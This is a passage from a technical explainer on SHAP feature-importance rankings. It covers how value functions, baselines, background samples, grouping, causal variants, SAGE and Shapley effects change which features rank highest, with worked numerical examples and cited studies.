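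Even a good estimate usually comes without a margin of error. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two of the main packages for conditional importance, shapr and xplainfi, don't provide confidence intervals with established coverage, so users can't tell from the output whether two features ranked next to each other are in the right order.

### Discarding impossible rows

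Two proposals try to keep the marginal function's focus on the model without using the model's output outside the data's support. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes ManifoldShap, which builds hybrid rows as usual, then uses a classifier to discard those that don't look like real data. In the earlier example, where every patient has both fever and cough or neither, the marginal value for a known fever was 40. ManifoldShap discards the impossible patient with a fever and no cough, and returns 80.

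Discarding implausible rows weakens an advantage of marginal values, which give no credit to features the model doesn't use. In the model f = x₁, the remaining rows are mainly those in which x₁ is close to x₂, so x₂ gets some credit again. The method also assumes that a classifier can identify where the support of the data ends, which is hard with many features.

Yeh and colleagues instead multiply the model's output for each hybrid row by the probability density of that row, so that implausible rows count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that the resulting SHAP values explain this product rather than the model. In their example, f = exp(x₁²/2) and the two features are independent standard normals. The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model's output. The product therefore depends only on x₂, and x₁ gets zero credit even though it is the only feature the model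 uses.

### Grouping correlated features

A simpler remedy is to treat a set of correlated features as one player. In the model 6x₁ − 5x₂ + 2x₃, the group of x₁ and x₂ has a marginal SHAP value of 6x₁ − 5x₂ and a score of 1.0. The group then ranks below x₃, which scores 1.6, and this is the right order if we care about variation in the output. In the duplication example, grouping a feature with its copy restores the score of 1.20, no matter how the model splits the weight between them.

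Grouping also makes the choice between marginal and conditional value functions less important, because both give every group the same SHAP value if the groups are independent of each other. The remedy therefore assumes that features are correlated mostly within groups.

To get a group's score, we have to add its features' signed SHAP values within each row and then average the absolute sums. Adding the features' scores instead would give 4.8 + 4.0 = 8.8 in the example, while the group's score is 1.0. Summing within rows is exact for marginal SHAP values if the group doesn't interact with other features. Otherwise, we need to recompute the SHAP values with the group as a single player, for the same reason as with categories stored in several columns.

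A group score does not show which member matters. The Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value, divides the credit among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such methods, recommends it over plain grouping when users need scores for both groups and members. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains that the members' Owen values always add up to the group's Shapley value because each one is the member's contribution to that value.

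With two identical thermometers, the Owen value gives cough 30 and each thermometer 15, so the duplicate no longer lowers fever's total credit. But the Owen value doesn't solve the problem of opposite weights. In the linear example, the marginal Owen values of x₁ and x₂ are still 6x₁ and −5x₂, with scores of 4.8 and 4.0, so it is safer to rank the group by its own score.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) find in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that the usefulness of Owen values depends critically on how the user defines the groups. Their main application is images, where common ways of dividing a picture into regions work poorly, but users must also choose groups for tabular data. If A correlates with B and B with C, while A and C are only weakly related, any cutoff for grouping them is somewhat arbitrary. Cickovic and Serafino warn that with many correlated variables,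 finding meaningful groups can become a research task in itself. Still, grouping needs no new estimator, and anyone can check whether the ranking of the groups changes under another reasonable division.

### Using causal knowledge

Frye and colleagues introduced asymmetric Shapley values, which use knowledge about which features cause which. They average only over the orders in which known causes arrive before their effects, rather than over every order, and use the conditional value function. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and each effect gets credit only for what it adds. This method gives up the symmetry condition but keeps the other three.

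In the model f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.9, suppose we know that x₂ causes x₁. Then we always add x₂ first and credit it with 0.9x₂, so the scores are 0.35 for x₁ and 0.72 for x₂. The feature that the model doesn't use now ranks first. If x₁ causes x₂ instead, the scores are 0.80 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends entirely on the assumed causal direction.

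Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 possible orders. Their global score averages signed values for the probability of each person's true income class, so the scores divide up the model's accuracy. In the marginal version, marital status scored much higher than relationship, a closely related feature with values such as "husband". The two scored equally in the ordinary conditional version. Sex had a fairly small score in the ordinary conditional ranking but the largest in the asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. It accounted for roughly 3% of the accuracy.

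The method is more practical than a full causal analysis because it needs only partial causal knowledge. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) argues for using it to rank genes, but Kumar and colleagues see its sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation. The method seems most useful for questions like that of sex and income, where the direction of cause is hardly in doubt.

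Asymmetric values still measure what we learn from observing a feature. Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* how this can mislead even with two independent causes. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose after the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes raises glucose by 40 units, and each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. Breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. Yet at a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% after 20 grams of carbohydrate and 3% after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective. This is collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated once we know their common effect.

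Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, observes the feature in question but intervenes to set the other features in the coalition. Intervening on glucose breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get a value of zero and glucose gets the credit for the more precise diagnosis. In a second simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley restored the expected direction. On measurements of eight proteins, it kept one protein's slight positive association with the target, which ordinary values had obscured or reversed.

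These values describe how features relate to the outcome in the world, so they are unsuitable for checking a model. A good diabetes model should use breakfast size, and an auditor would want to know that it does. The method also assumes a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. It requires fitting two models for every feature and coalition. Martin and Haufe have not tested faster approximations.

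## How does the choice of baseline change the ranking?

When features are independent, marginal and conditional SHAP values agree, but the ranking still depends on the baseline because the size of each SHAP value depends on the base value we compare the prediction with. Kumar and colleagues describe SHAP values as explaining why the model returned f(x) rather than its average output, and point out that this average may not match any real case. For example, the original fever-and-cough tree has a base value of 20 but only returns 0 or 80.

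### A ranking that reverses

Let f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed. x₁ has mean 100 and standard deviation 1, and x₂ has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. If the baseline is a row of zeros, the SHAP values are x₁ and x₂ themselves, and their mean absolute values are about 100 and 8. If the baseline is the mean row, the SHAP values are x₁ − 100 and x₂, and their mean absolute values are about 0.8 and 8, which reverses the ranking.

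Both calculations are correct. Every prediction is about 100 higher than it would be if x₁ were zero. But x₁ is never close to zero in the data, and it explains little of why predictions differ from one another, which is what most readers of a ranking want to know.

Zero is also an arbitrary point on many scales. Suppose a linear model uses body temperature in Fahrenheit, with a mean of 98.6 and a weight of 1. With a zero baseline, temperature's importance score is 98.6. A model that uses Celsius needs a weight of 1.8 to make the same predictions, and its score is 1.8 × 37 = 66.6. With the mean as the baseline, the two scores are equal.

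A less extreme baseline can have the same effect. If we explain the rows in the first example by comparing them with another group whose mean for x₁ is 120, x₁ ranks first again, with a score of 20 that mostly reflects the gap between the groups.

### When the background mean is enough

In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its background mean, so two backgrounds with the same means give the same ranking. A single row of those means can replace the full background dataset without changing the ranking.

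This is no longer true when the model is nonlinear. If f = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), the SHAP value of x₁ is g₁(x₁) minus the average of g₁ over the background, so it depends on the whole background distribution of x₁. If features interact, it also depends on which feature values occur together in the background.

Replacing the background data with its mean can move a feature from first place to last. Suppose f = x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃, where every feature is 1 or −1 equally often, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and x₃ is independent of them. The product x₁x₂ is 1 in every row, so only x₃ makes the predictions differ. With all the data as background, fixing either x₁ or x₂ lowers the expected product from 1 to 0, and fixing the other raises it back to 1. Each feature's contribution to the product averages to zero over the two orders, so the scores are 0, 0 and 0.3. With the mean row (0, 0, 0) as the baseline,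 the product stays at 0 until both x₁ and x₂ are fixed, so the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

### One applicant, several comparisons

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a moving company whose model recommends only men who lift well. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The table shows the marginal SHAP values for a man who lifts well. The first three rows are Merrick and Taly's figures, and the others follow from the same formula.

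| Comparison | SHAP value of sex | SHAP value of lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Actual applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Sex and lifting drawn separately | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All four combinations equally often | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| A woman who doesn't lift well | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A man who doesn't lift well | 0 | 1 |
| A woman who lifts well | 1 | 0 |

The model treats sex and lifting identically, but sex gets little credit in the first row because 90% of the applicants are men. Swapping this man's sex for another applicant's therefore usually changes nothing. Averaged over all applicants, the global scores are 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting when the background is the actual applicants, and 0.25 and 0.35 when the background contains all four combinations equally often.

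In a fairness audit, a background containing only men would give sex a SHAP value of exactly zero for every man, even if the model rejected all women. Auditors should therefore choose the background themselves, or at least inspect it.

### The usual choices

| Baseline | What we compare each row with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Row of zeros | A case in which every feature is zero | Scores depend on where each scale has its zero |
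| Mean or median row | A typical value of each feature | The row may be impossible |
| Sample of training rows | The training population | Sampling noise, and little credit for common values |
| Chosen reference group | That group, such as customers who repaid | Gaps between groups can dominate the ranking |
| Rows near the explained one | Similar cases | Features on which the rows match get little or no credit |

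Many neural networks use standardized features, for which zero is the mean. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, warn about yes-or-no features coded as 1 and 0. With a zero baseline, any feature whose value is 0 gets a SHAP value of 0, so the absence of a symptom can never be credited with any effect on the prediction.

A mean row can contain values that no real row has. In the fever-and-cough data, the mean patient has a value of 0.5 for both fever and cough, and the tree's output for this patient depends on where the software happened to place the split thresholds. A median row avoids fractions but can still combine values that never occur together.

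The baseline can change which regions get the most credit for a climate prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Mamalakis and colleagues on a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and the tropics and subtropics get broad credit. With the 1850–1880 average, they explain what made 2022 warmer than the preindustrial period, and land and midlatitude oceans stand out. With 2025 as the baseline, the difference is only 0.3°C and all the attributions are small.

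Reference groups are useful when someone has a particular contrast in mind, which *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes to be the normal case. *Do not explain without context* (2021) compares one credit applicant with all applicants, with those who defaulted and with those who repaid, and the importance of the features changes each time. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) also recommends choosing the background to fit the contrast. In its example, one feature seems to protect an applicant from rejection because the applicant is compared with the entire training set.

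Comparing each row with a similar baseline works better for single explanations than for global rankings. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal with a baseline that matches the applicant on anything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get an attribution of zero, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. In a global ranking built this way, age would come last however much the model relied on it. Each row would also have its own base value, so the average would mix attributions measured against different baselines.

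Izzo and colleagues propose a baseline at the decision threshold, such as a row where a classifier returns exactly 50%. Many rows meet this condition, so for a network with one layer, they set each feature with a positive weight to its p-th quantile and each feature with a negative weight to its (1 − p)-th, then raise p until the output reaches 50%. They compared baselines by replacing the highest-ranked features with their averages, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it became. A background drawn from the data gave the best rankings on 100 simulated datasets, while the threshold baseline gave the best rankings on a sample of 300 credit card clients. Izzo and colleagues conclude that the two rank features about equally well, and that the main reason to use the threshold baseline is that it makes the SHAP values easier to interpret. The computation needed to find this baseline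 grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) has a similar aim for text, where missing words need replacements that carry no information about the label. Ordinary replacements often do carry such information. In an altered film review, "plot is fun but brief", changing "plot" to "practice" raised the model's probability of a negative review from 3% to 51%.

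### The baseline inside path-dependent TreeSHAP

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data from the user, but it still compares each row with a baseline, which is the training data as summarized by the cover counts in each tree. Sundararajan and Najmi found the original paper unclear about which distribution it assumed, and Scott Lundberg told them by email that it was "the distribution generated by the tree".

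Path-dependent TreeSHAP takes its baseline from the training counts stored in the trees, so the user can't change the baseline without changing those counts. If a bank trained its model on loans from 2019 and now explains applicants from 2026, this method compares the new applicants with the old ones, and any shift in income between those years adds to income's score. To compare the new applicants with each other, or with customers who repaid, the bank needs the interventional version.

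### Many Shapley values, one uniqueness theorem

Sundararajan and Najmi use the variety of baselines and value functions to criticize how researchers justify SHAP. Some methods retrain the model on every subset of features. Others condition on the known features, draw each missing feature separately from its own distribution, or copy the missing values from a single reference row. Researchers can cite Shapley's theorem in support of any of these methods, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one value function over another.

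Baseline Shapley always uses a single reference row x′ as the baseline. It satisfies versions of the dummy, additivity and symmetry conditions that are stated in terms of the model instead of the game. For example, a feature the model doesn't use gets zero. It also satisfies two other conditions. Converting a feature's units throughout, including in the baseline, doesn't change any attribution, and if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature doesn't lower its attribution. Given some minor technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all five.

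Stating conditions on the model is an improvement over stating them on an abstract game, because people can judge them more easily. In Sundararajan and Najmi's test on diabetes data, a linear model used only three of the ten features, and Baseline Shapley gave the other seven attributions of zero.

But the theorem assumes that the baseline x′ has already been chosen. In the first example, the zero row and the mean row both satisfy every condition but produce opposite rankings. Even with a fixed baseline, the result depends on which conditions we accept. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the row. It has its own uniqueness theorem, with a different condition in place of the last condition. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of zeros and a row of 5 and 1, Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and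 36.

When no single row is an obvious baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest drawing baselines at random and averaging the results. This amounts to using the marginal value function, and the analyst still has to choose which rows to draw from.

Sarpong and Commey respond to such criticism by arguing that results should differ because different baselines correspond to different comparisons. They consider baseline dependence a fault only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the one correct attribution. This seems right, though stating a baseline doesn't make it sensible. Researchers could truthfully report that x₁ scored 100 against a row of zeros and still mislead most of their readers.

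### How much the choice of 100 rows matters

Most users take a random sample of the training data as the baseline, often 100 rows, because more rows take longer. A new sample alone can change the explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP on an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, five times for each row, with a new baseline sample of 100 rows each time. For each row, they identified the feature whose SHAP value had the largest average size over the five runs, then counted how often it came first.

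They compared random samples with a compressed background, for which an algorithm picks 100 rows that together resemble the full training set.

| Dataset | Leading feature keeps first place: random, compressed | Two runs disagree on first place: random, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | about 96–97% for both | 4.4%, 4.9% |
| Diabetes | about 96–97% for both | 5.9%, 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 70.2%, 80.3% | 42.9%, 32.0% |

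The last column is the stricter test, since the leading feature in the other column comes from the same five runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many SHAP values in the Give Me Some Credit data are small and close together, so slight changes reorder them. Rankings for some rows in the other datasets are also unstable. For one German Credit applicant, to whom the model assigned a 94% probability of being a bad risk, loan size ranked anywhere from first to sixth.

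Hwang and colleagues caution that their runs may differ in which coalitions KernelSHAP sampled as well as in the background data. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so the budget of 1,024 covers every coalition, and the background probably explains the differences between runs. German Credit has 16 features. When they used all 790 training rows as background, the top three features still differed in about 9–13% of comparisons between runs for most of the methods they tested. Using every row leaves no background sampling, so these remaining differences must come from the coalitions.

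Larger background samples made the rankings more consistent between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed between two random runs in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and 19% with 1,600.

Another common shortcut is to summarize the training data with 100 k-means cluster centers. This gave nearly the same explanation every time, but often the wrong one for a comparison with the training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features from the k-means background differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples and 16% for the compressed background. The centers define a different baseline and may not be real rows.

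### How much of this survives averaging

These figures are for single rows, and a global ranking should be more stable. But averaging over more rows does not remove background error, because the explained rows usually share one background sample.

Suppose a feature in a linear model is normally distributed. The mean of 100 random background rows typically misses the true mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, which shifts the feature's SHAP value in every row by the same amount and in the same direction. This can easily swap the ranks of two features with similar SHAP values in a single row. The global score rises by only about 0.5%, because the shift increases the absolute value in some rows and decreases it in others, and these changes nearly cancel.

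Scores are more sensitive to the choice of background rows when a feature has rare values. Suppose a feature with a weight of 1 equals 10 in 1% of rows and 0 in the rest. With 100 background rows, its score is 0.10 if none of them is a rare row (about a 37% chance), 0.20 if one is (37%) and 0.30 if two are (18%). Explaining more rows with the same background, even a million, wouldn't correct for the number of rare rows it happens to contain.

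Yuan, Liu and colleagues directly tested how background size affects global rankings in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022). They trained a neural network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients and explained 13,476 admissions with SHAP's explainer for neural networks. For each background size, they drew 100 samples, ranked 21 variables with each sample and divided every ranking into quarters. The table shows the average overlap between two rankings, which is the number of variables that both place in a given quarter divided by the number that at least one places there.

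| Background rows | Top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Two rankings agreed on which variables belonged in the top quarter about 70% of the time with 100 background rows and 80% with 1,000, assuming most mismatches involved one variable trading places with another. The exact order was less stable. A score for matching neighbors, which is 1 for identical rankings, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. These results come from one network and one dataset, but they suggest that averaging preserves the broad groups of important and unimportant variables much better than their exact positions.

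### What to state about the baseline

Three of the ten items in Sarpong and Commey's checklist for studies that use feature attributions concern the choices in this section. Under these items, researchers should state the reference row or distribution and how many rows they drew from it, name the value function, and report the sampling budget, the random seeds and some measure of uncertainty.

One run is enough to estimate the uncertainty that background sampling adds to marginal SHAP values. Merrick and Taly calculate a confidence interval from the spread of the values computed against each background row separately. For the patient with both fever and cough, fever's four values average 30, with a standard deviation of about 33, so a random background of 100 patients gives a 95% interval of roughly ±6.5.

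For a global ranking, it is simpler to draw the background several times and report the range of positions for each feature. Hwang and colleagues suggest a similar report for single rows, with a "stable core" of features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs. If the choice of comparison is open to question, analysts should repeat the ranking with another reasonable baseline. For a bank's credit model, the report might read: "We used interventional TreeSHAP on the log-odds, with 1,000 background rows drawn at random from customers who repaid (seed 7). The top four features kept their positions in five draws, and the fifth and sixth traded places when we used all customers instead."

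## Does the ranking show which features are useful and which can be dropped?

A high mean absolute SHAP value shows that a feature moves the predictions, but not whether it improves them, because the calculation doesn't use the true outcomes. Suppose the outcome is y = x₁ and the model is f = x₁ + x₂, where the two features are independent and standard normal. The SHAP values are x₁ and x₂, so both features score 0.80, even though x₂ is unrelated to the outcome and causes all of the model's errors.

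Overfitting can produce models like this. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 features and an outcome unrelated to any of them, then fitted XGBoost to a small training set. The model learned chance patterns, and the SHAP scores showed which features it relied on. Permutation importance, computed on test data, rated all 20 as irrelevant. Molnar and colleagues regard both results as correct, because SHAP measures what the model uses, while permutation importance on test data measures what helps it predict new cases.

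### Permutation importance and SAGE

In the example above, the model's mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises it to 3, so x₁ has a permutation importance of 2. Shuffling x₂ replaces noise with equally bad noise, so x₂ has an importance of 0. Permutation importance therefore shows that x₂ is useless, but not that it makes the model's predictions worse.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), a method that can show when a feature harms the model's performance. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to the model's error on the whole dataset instead of to a single prediction. The value of a coalition is how much knowing its features reduces the error, compared with always predicting the model's average output.

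The model in the example predicts 0 when no features are known, and its mean squared error is 1. If only x₁ is known, the expected output is x₁, which equals the target, so the error is 0. If only x₂ is known, the error is 2, and with both known it is 1. Adding x₁ reduces the error by 1 whether it comes first or second, while adding x₂ always increases it by 1. The SAGE values are therefore 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. They sum to 0 because the full model has the same error as the constant prediction 0.

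| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE value | 1 | −1 |

A SAGE value is also the average of a feature's SHAP values when we explain each row's error instead of its prediction. SAGE keeps the signs when averaging because a negative value means that the feature makes the model worse. Calculating SAGE this way would mean explaining hundreds or thousands of rows. Covert and colleagues instead sample rows together with the orders in which features are added, and average the changes in error directly, which took between 100 and 10,000 times fewer model evaluations.

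SAGE can use either value function. Covert and colleagues define it with the conditional one, but in practice they draw missing features from the marginal distribution, as Lundberg and Lee did.

### How well SAGE predicts the value of a set of features

Covert and colleagues tested whether the total importance score of a set of features predicts how well a model trained on only those features performs. For each of five datasets, they drew several thousand sets of features, retrained a model on each set and measured the correlation between the models' performance and the sets' total scores.

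| Dataset | Permutation importance | Retraining without each feature | One model per feature | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.9918 | 0.9779 | 0.9666 | 0.9937 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.9798 | 0.9651 | 0.9587 | 0.9815 |
| German credit | 0.9571 | 0.2621 | 0.9542 | 0.9565 |
| Breast cancer genes | 0.8581 | −0.0371 | 0.8718 | 0.8611 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.4855 | −0.4536 | 0.4865 | 0.4868 |

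SAGE came first on three datasets, but never by more than 0.002, so these results give little reason to prefer it to permutation importance. The test didn't include mean absolute SHAP values, so it doesn't show that SAGE beats them either. The clearest result is that retraining without one feature at a time failed. Removing a single pixel from an image hardly affects a retrained model, so this method's scores for the digits were mostly noise.

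A second test retrained the digit classifier on small sets of pixels. SAGE was the best of the five methods at picking useful pixels, and the single-feature models were the best at picking useless ones.

SAGE seems most useful for finding out why a model has started to fail. In the bank data, Covert and colleagues changed the length of a phone call from minutes to seconds but left the model unchanged. The model's loss rose from 0.204 to 0.870, far worse than the 0.361 from predicting the base rate. SAGE values sum to the improvement over a constant prediction, so they now summed to about −0.5, and the value for call length made the source of the problem obvious. A mean absolute SHAP value can't show this, because it is the same whether a feature moves predictions toward the truth or away from it.

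### Shapley effects

Shapley effects divide the variance of a model's output among its features. According to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), Owen introduced the idea in 2014. The value of a coalition, or set of features, is the variance of the expected output given those features, Var(E[f(X) | Xₛ]). *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) cites as advantages that the effects are never negative and that they add up to the total variance, so we can report them as percentages.

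The second fever-and-cough tree, which adds 10 points for a cough, predicts 90, 0, 10 and 0, with a variance of 1,425. Knowing only about the cough explains 625 of this. Knowing only about the fever explains 400, so adding the cough explains the other 1,025. Cough's Shapley effect is the average of 625 and 1,025, which is 825, or 58% of the variance. Fever's is the remaining 600, or 42%. The mean absolute SHAP values of 25 and 20 gave the same order, but their sum doesn't correspond to a natural total such as the variance.

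A percentage of variance is easier to interpret than a mean absolute SHAP value, but it still doesn't measure accuracy. In the example at the start of this section, x₁ and x₂ each get 50%. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that Shapley effects also can't separate interactions from correlations. A feature may get a large share because it interacts with another feature or because it carries the same information.

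### Confidence intervals for conditional SAGE

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides confidence intervals for what it calls conditional SAGE. This version measures error against the model's full prediction instead of the true outcome, so it is a Shapley effect before conversion to a percentage and can't identify a harmful feature.

The method uses one part of the data to estimate how the features depend on one another and a separate part to calculate the scores. It also corrects the bias from averaging only a few samples of the missing features. In simulations with five independent features and 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, this fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other, and more data did not improve it. The paper recommends scoring such features as a group or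 estimating the standard error by resampling.

In an application to concrete strength, all eight features scored significantly above zero. The 95% interval for age, the top feature, was about 97 to 119, well above the 54 to 75 for cement. Lower in the ranking, the intervals for fine aggregate (8 to 16) and slag (7 to 13) overlap, so their order is uncertain.

A significant conditional score doesn't mean the model needs the feature. In another simulation, the model never used one of the features, but that feature had a correlation of 0.8 with a feature it did use. The unused feature's conditional score was significant in all 60 repetitions, while its marginal score was significant in 5% of them, the false positive rate expected at this confidence level.

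### A score of zero for a feature that matters

Practitioners also use SHAP rankings to shorten the list of features. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) collected examples from the sciences in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Researchers studying wastewater treatment picked the top four of 32 features for a closer look, and researchers studying aging picked the top 20 of 48. Bhattacharjee et al. found that scientists often mention dropping the low-ranking features but are careful about doing it.

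A feature can have a marginal SHAP value of exactly zero in every row and still affect the predictions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed an example using a function of two features, with data that lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring, yet points that differ only in that feature get different predictions.

In a smaller example, a factory has three machines that appear equally often in the data. Machines A and B are in Leeds, and C is in York. A model uses machine and city as features to predict how far each machine's output will be above or below target. Only three combinations of machine and city occur in the data, but the model also returns predictions for the other three.

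| Machine | Leeds | York |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −50 (never occurs) |
| B | −10 | 50 (never occurs) |
| C | 0 (never occurs) | 0 |

The base value is 0. Suppose we are explaining the output for machine A in Leeds, and we first learn that the machine is A. The marginal value function draws the city from all the data, which gives Leeds two thirds of the time and York one third. The expected output is (2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × (−50) = −10, so the machine's contribution is −10. If we learn the city first, the average output over all three machines in Leeds is 0, and learning that the machine is A then raises it to 10. The machine's two contributions, −10 and 10, average to zero.

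The same happens for machine B with the signs reversed, and machine C contributes nothing in either order. The machine's mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 0, while the city's is 6.7. This ranking is backwards, because among real rows the machine alone determines the prediction, so the city adds nothing once we know the machine.

The cancellation depends entirely on the two values in the York column that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such examples with linear programming, a standard optimization method, which they could use because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They divided the feature space into a grid, required the first feature's SHAP values to be zero wherever there was data, and maximized the difference between two predictions whose inputs differ only in that feature.

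The conditional value function doesn't have this problem, because it uses only rows that can occur. It gives the machine SHAP values of 10, −10 and 0, and the city zero in every row. In general, multiplying a feature's conditional SHAP value by the prediction in each row and averaging over rows gives the feature's Shapley effect. That effect includes the variance the feature explains when it is added last, so it can be zero only if the other features determine the prediction.

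An ordinary model is unlikely to produce an exact cancellation by accident, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no example of a trained model that did. In the factory example, the outputs for impossible rows had to be five times as large as those for real ones. But partial cancellation can happen without being designed, and training does not control a model's outputs for impossible rows.

### Shuffling every column

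As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing any SHAP values. Every feature keeps its own distribution but loses its dependence on the others. We then use the shuffled table both as the background data and as the rows to explain, and average the absolute SHAP values as usual. This takes a few lines of code and no changes to the SHAP package.

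In the factory example, all six combinations now appear. In York, the machine's SHAP value is −30 for machine A and 30 for machine B. These two combinations make up two ninths of the shuffled rows, so the machine's score rises from 0 to 6.7, a clear warning against dropping it. The city scores 8.9 and still ranks first, although it remains redundant for real rows. Shuffling therefore makes it safer to drop a feature with a low score, but a high score still doesn't show that a feature is necessary.

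Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that the shuffled table could contain, the model ignores that feature on all of those combinations. The idea of the proof is to write the SHAP value as a difference between two averages:

φᵢ = (average expected output just after feature i arrives) − (average expected output just before)

The second average can't depend on xᵢ, because feature i is still missing. If φᵢ is zero everywhere, the first average can't depend on xᵢ either. The first average includes the model's output f with a weight of 1/d, where d is the number of features, because feature i is added last in 1/d of the orders. It remains to show that the other terms can't cancel the dependence of f on xᵢ.

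Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that taking the first average is reversible, so we can recover f from the average. Reversing the operation doesn't introduce a dependence on xᵢ, so f can't depend on xᵢ. They prove reversibility using the theory of Lie algebras, which deals with operations whose order matters.

### How strong is the guarantee?

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's score on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε over the shuffled rows.

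This bound is weak. Always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25 for any such model, so the bound is informative only when d²ε is below 0.25. With 10 features, the score must be below 0.0025, and with 100 features below 0.000025. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 with 10 features requires a score of at most 0.0001.

The proof gives a more useful bound if we replace the mean absolute value with the root mean square, r. The error is then at most d²r². With 10 features, this bound starts to be informative when r falls to 0.05, whereas the mean absolute value would have to fall to 0.0025. The factor d² comes from the equal division of interactions described earlier. A feature's smallest possible share of an interaction is 1/d, when the interaction involves all the features, so the squared interaction can be d² times as large as the squared share.

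We can therefore replace d with the size of the model's largest interaction. An ensemble of depth-6 trees can't combine more than six features in one interaction if we explain the sum of its trees, such as the log-odds. The error from averaging a feature out is then at most 36r², even with hundreds of features.

The bound covers the average error on shuffled rows, but the error on real rows can be larger. In the factory example, machine C in York makes up a third of the real data but only a ninth of the shuffled data, so an error there counts three times as much in the real data. The difference can be far greater when features are strongly correlated. The theorem also concerns changes in the model's predictions, not their accuracy. In the first example of this section, x₂ has a high score even though dropping it would remove all of the model's error.

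A similar theorem applies to KernelSHAP, with an extra term for how far its estimates are from the values they converge to. The theorem doesn't require those values to be good approximations of the true SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for removing features. Their result is most useful to people who already use SHAP for this purpose, because shuffling the columns takes almost no extra work.

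### Redundant features with positive scores

The opposite mistake is to keep a feature for its high score when the other features already contain its information. In an example from *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026), x₁ influences x₂, x₂ influences x₃, and x₃ influences the outcome, with independent noise of variance 1 added at each step. Once we know x₃, x₁ and x₂ don't help predict the outcome.

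The table shows how much more of the outcome's variance is explained when each feature is added, using the best possible model for each set of features.

| Order of arrival | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
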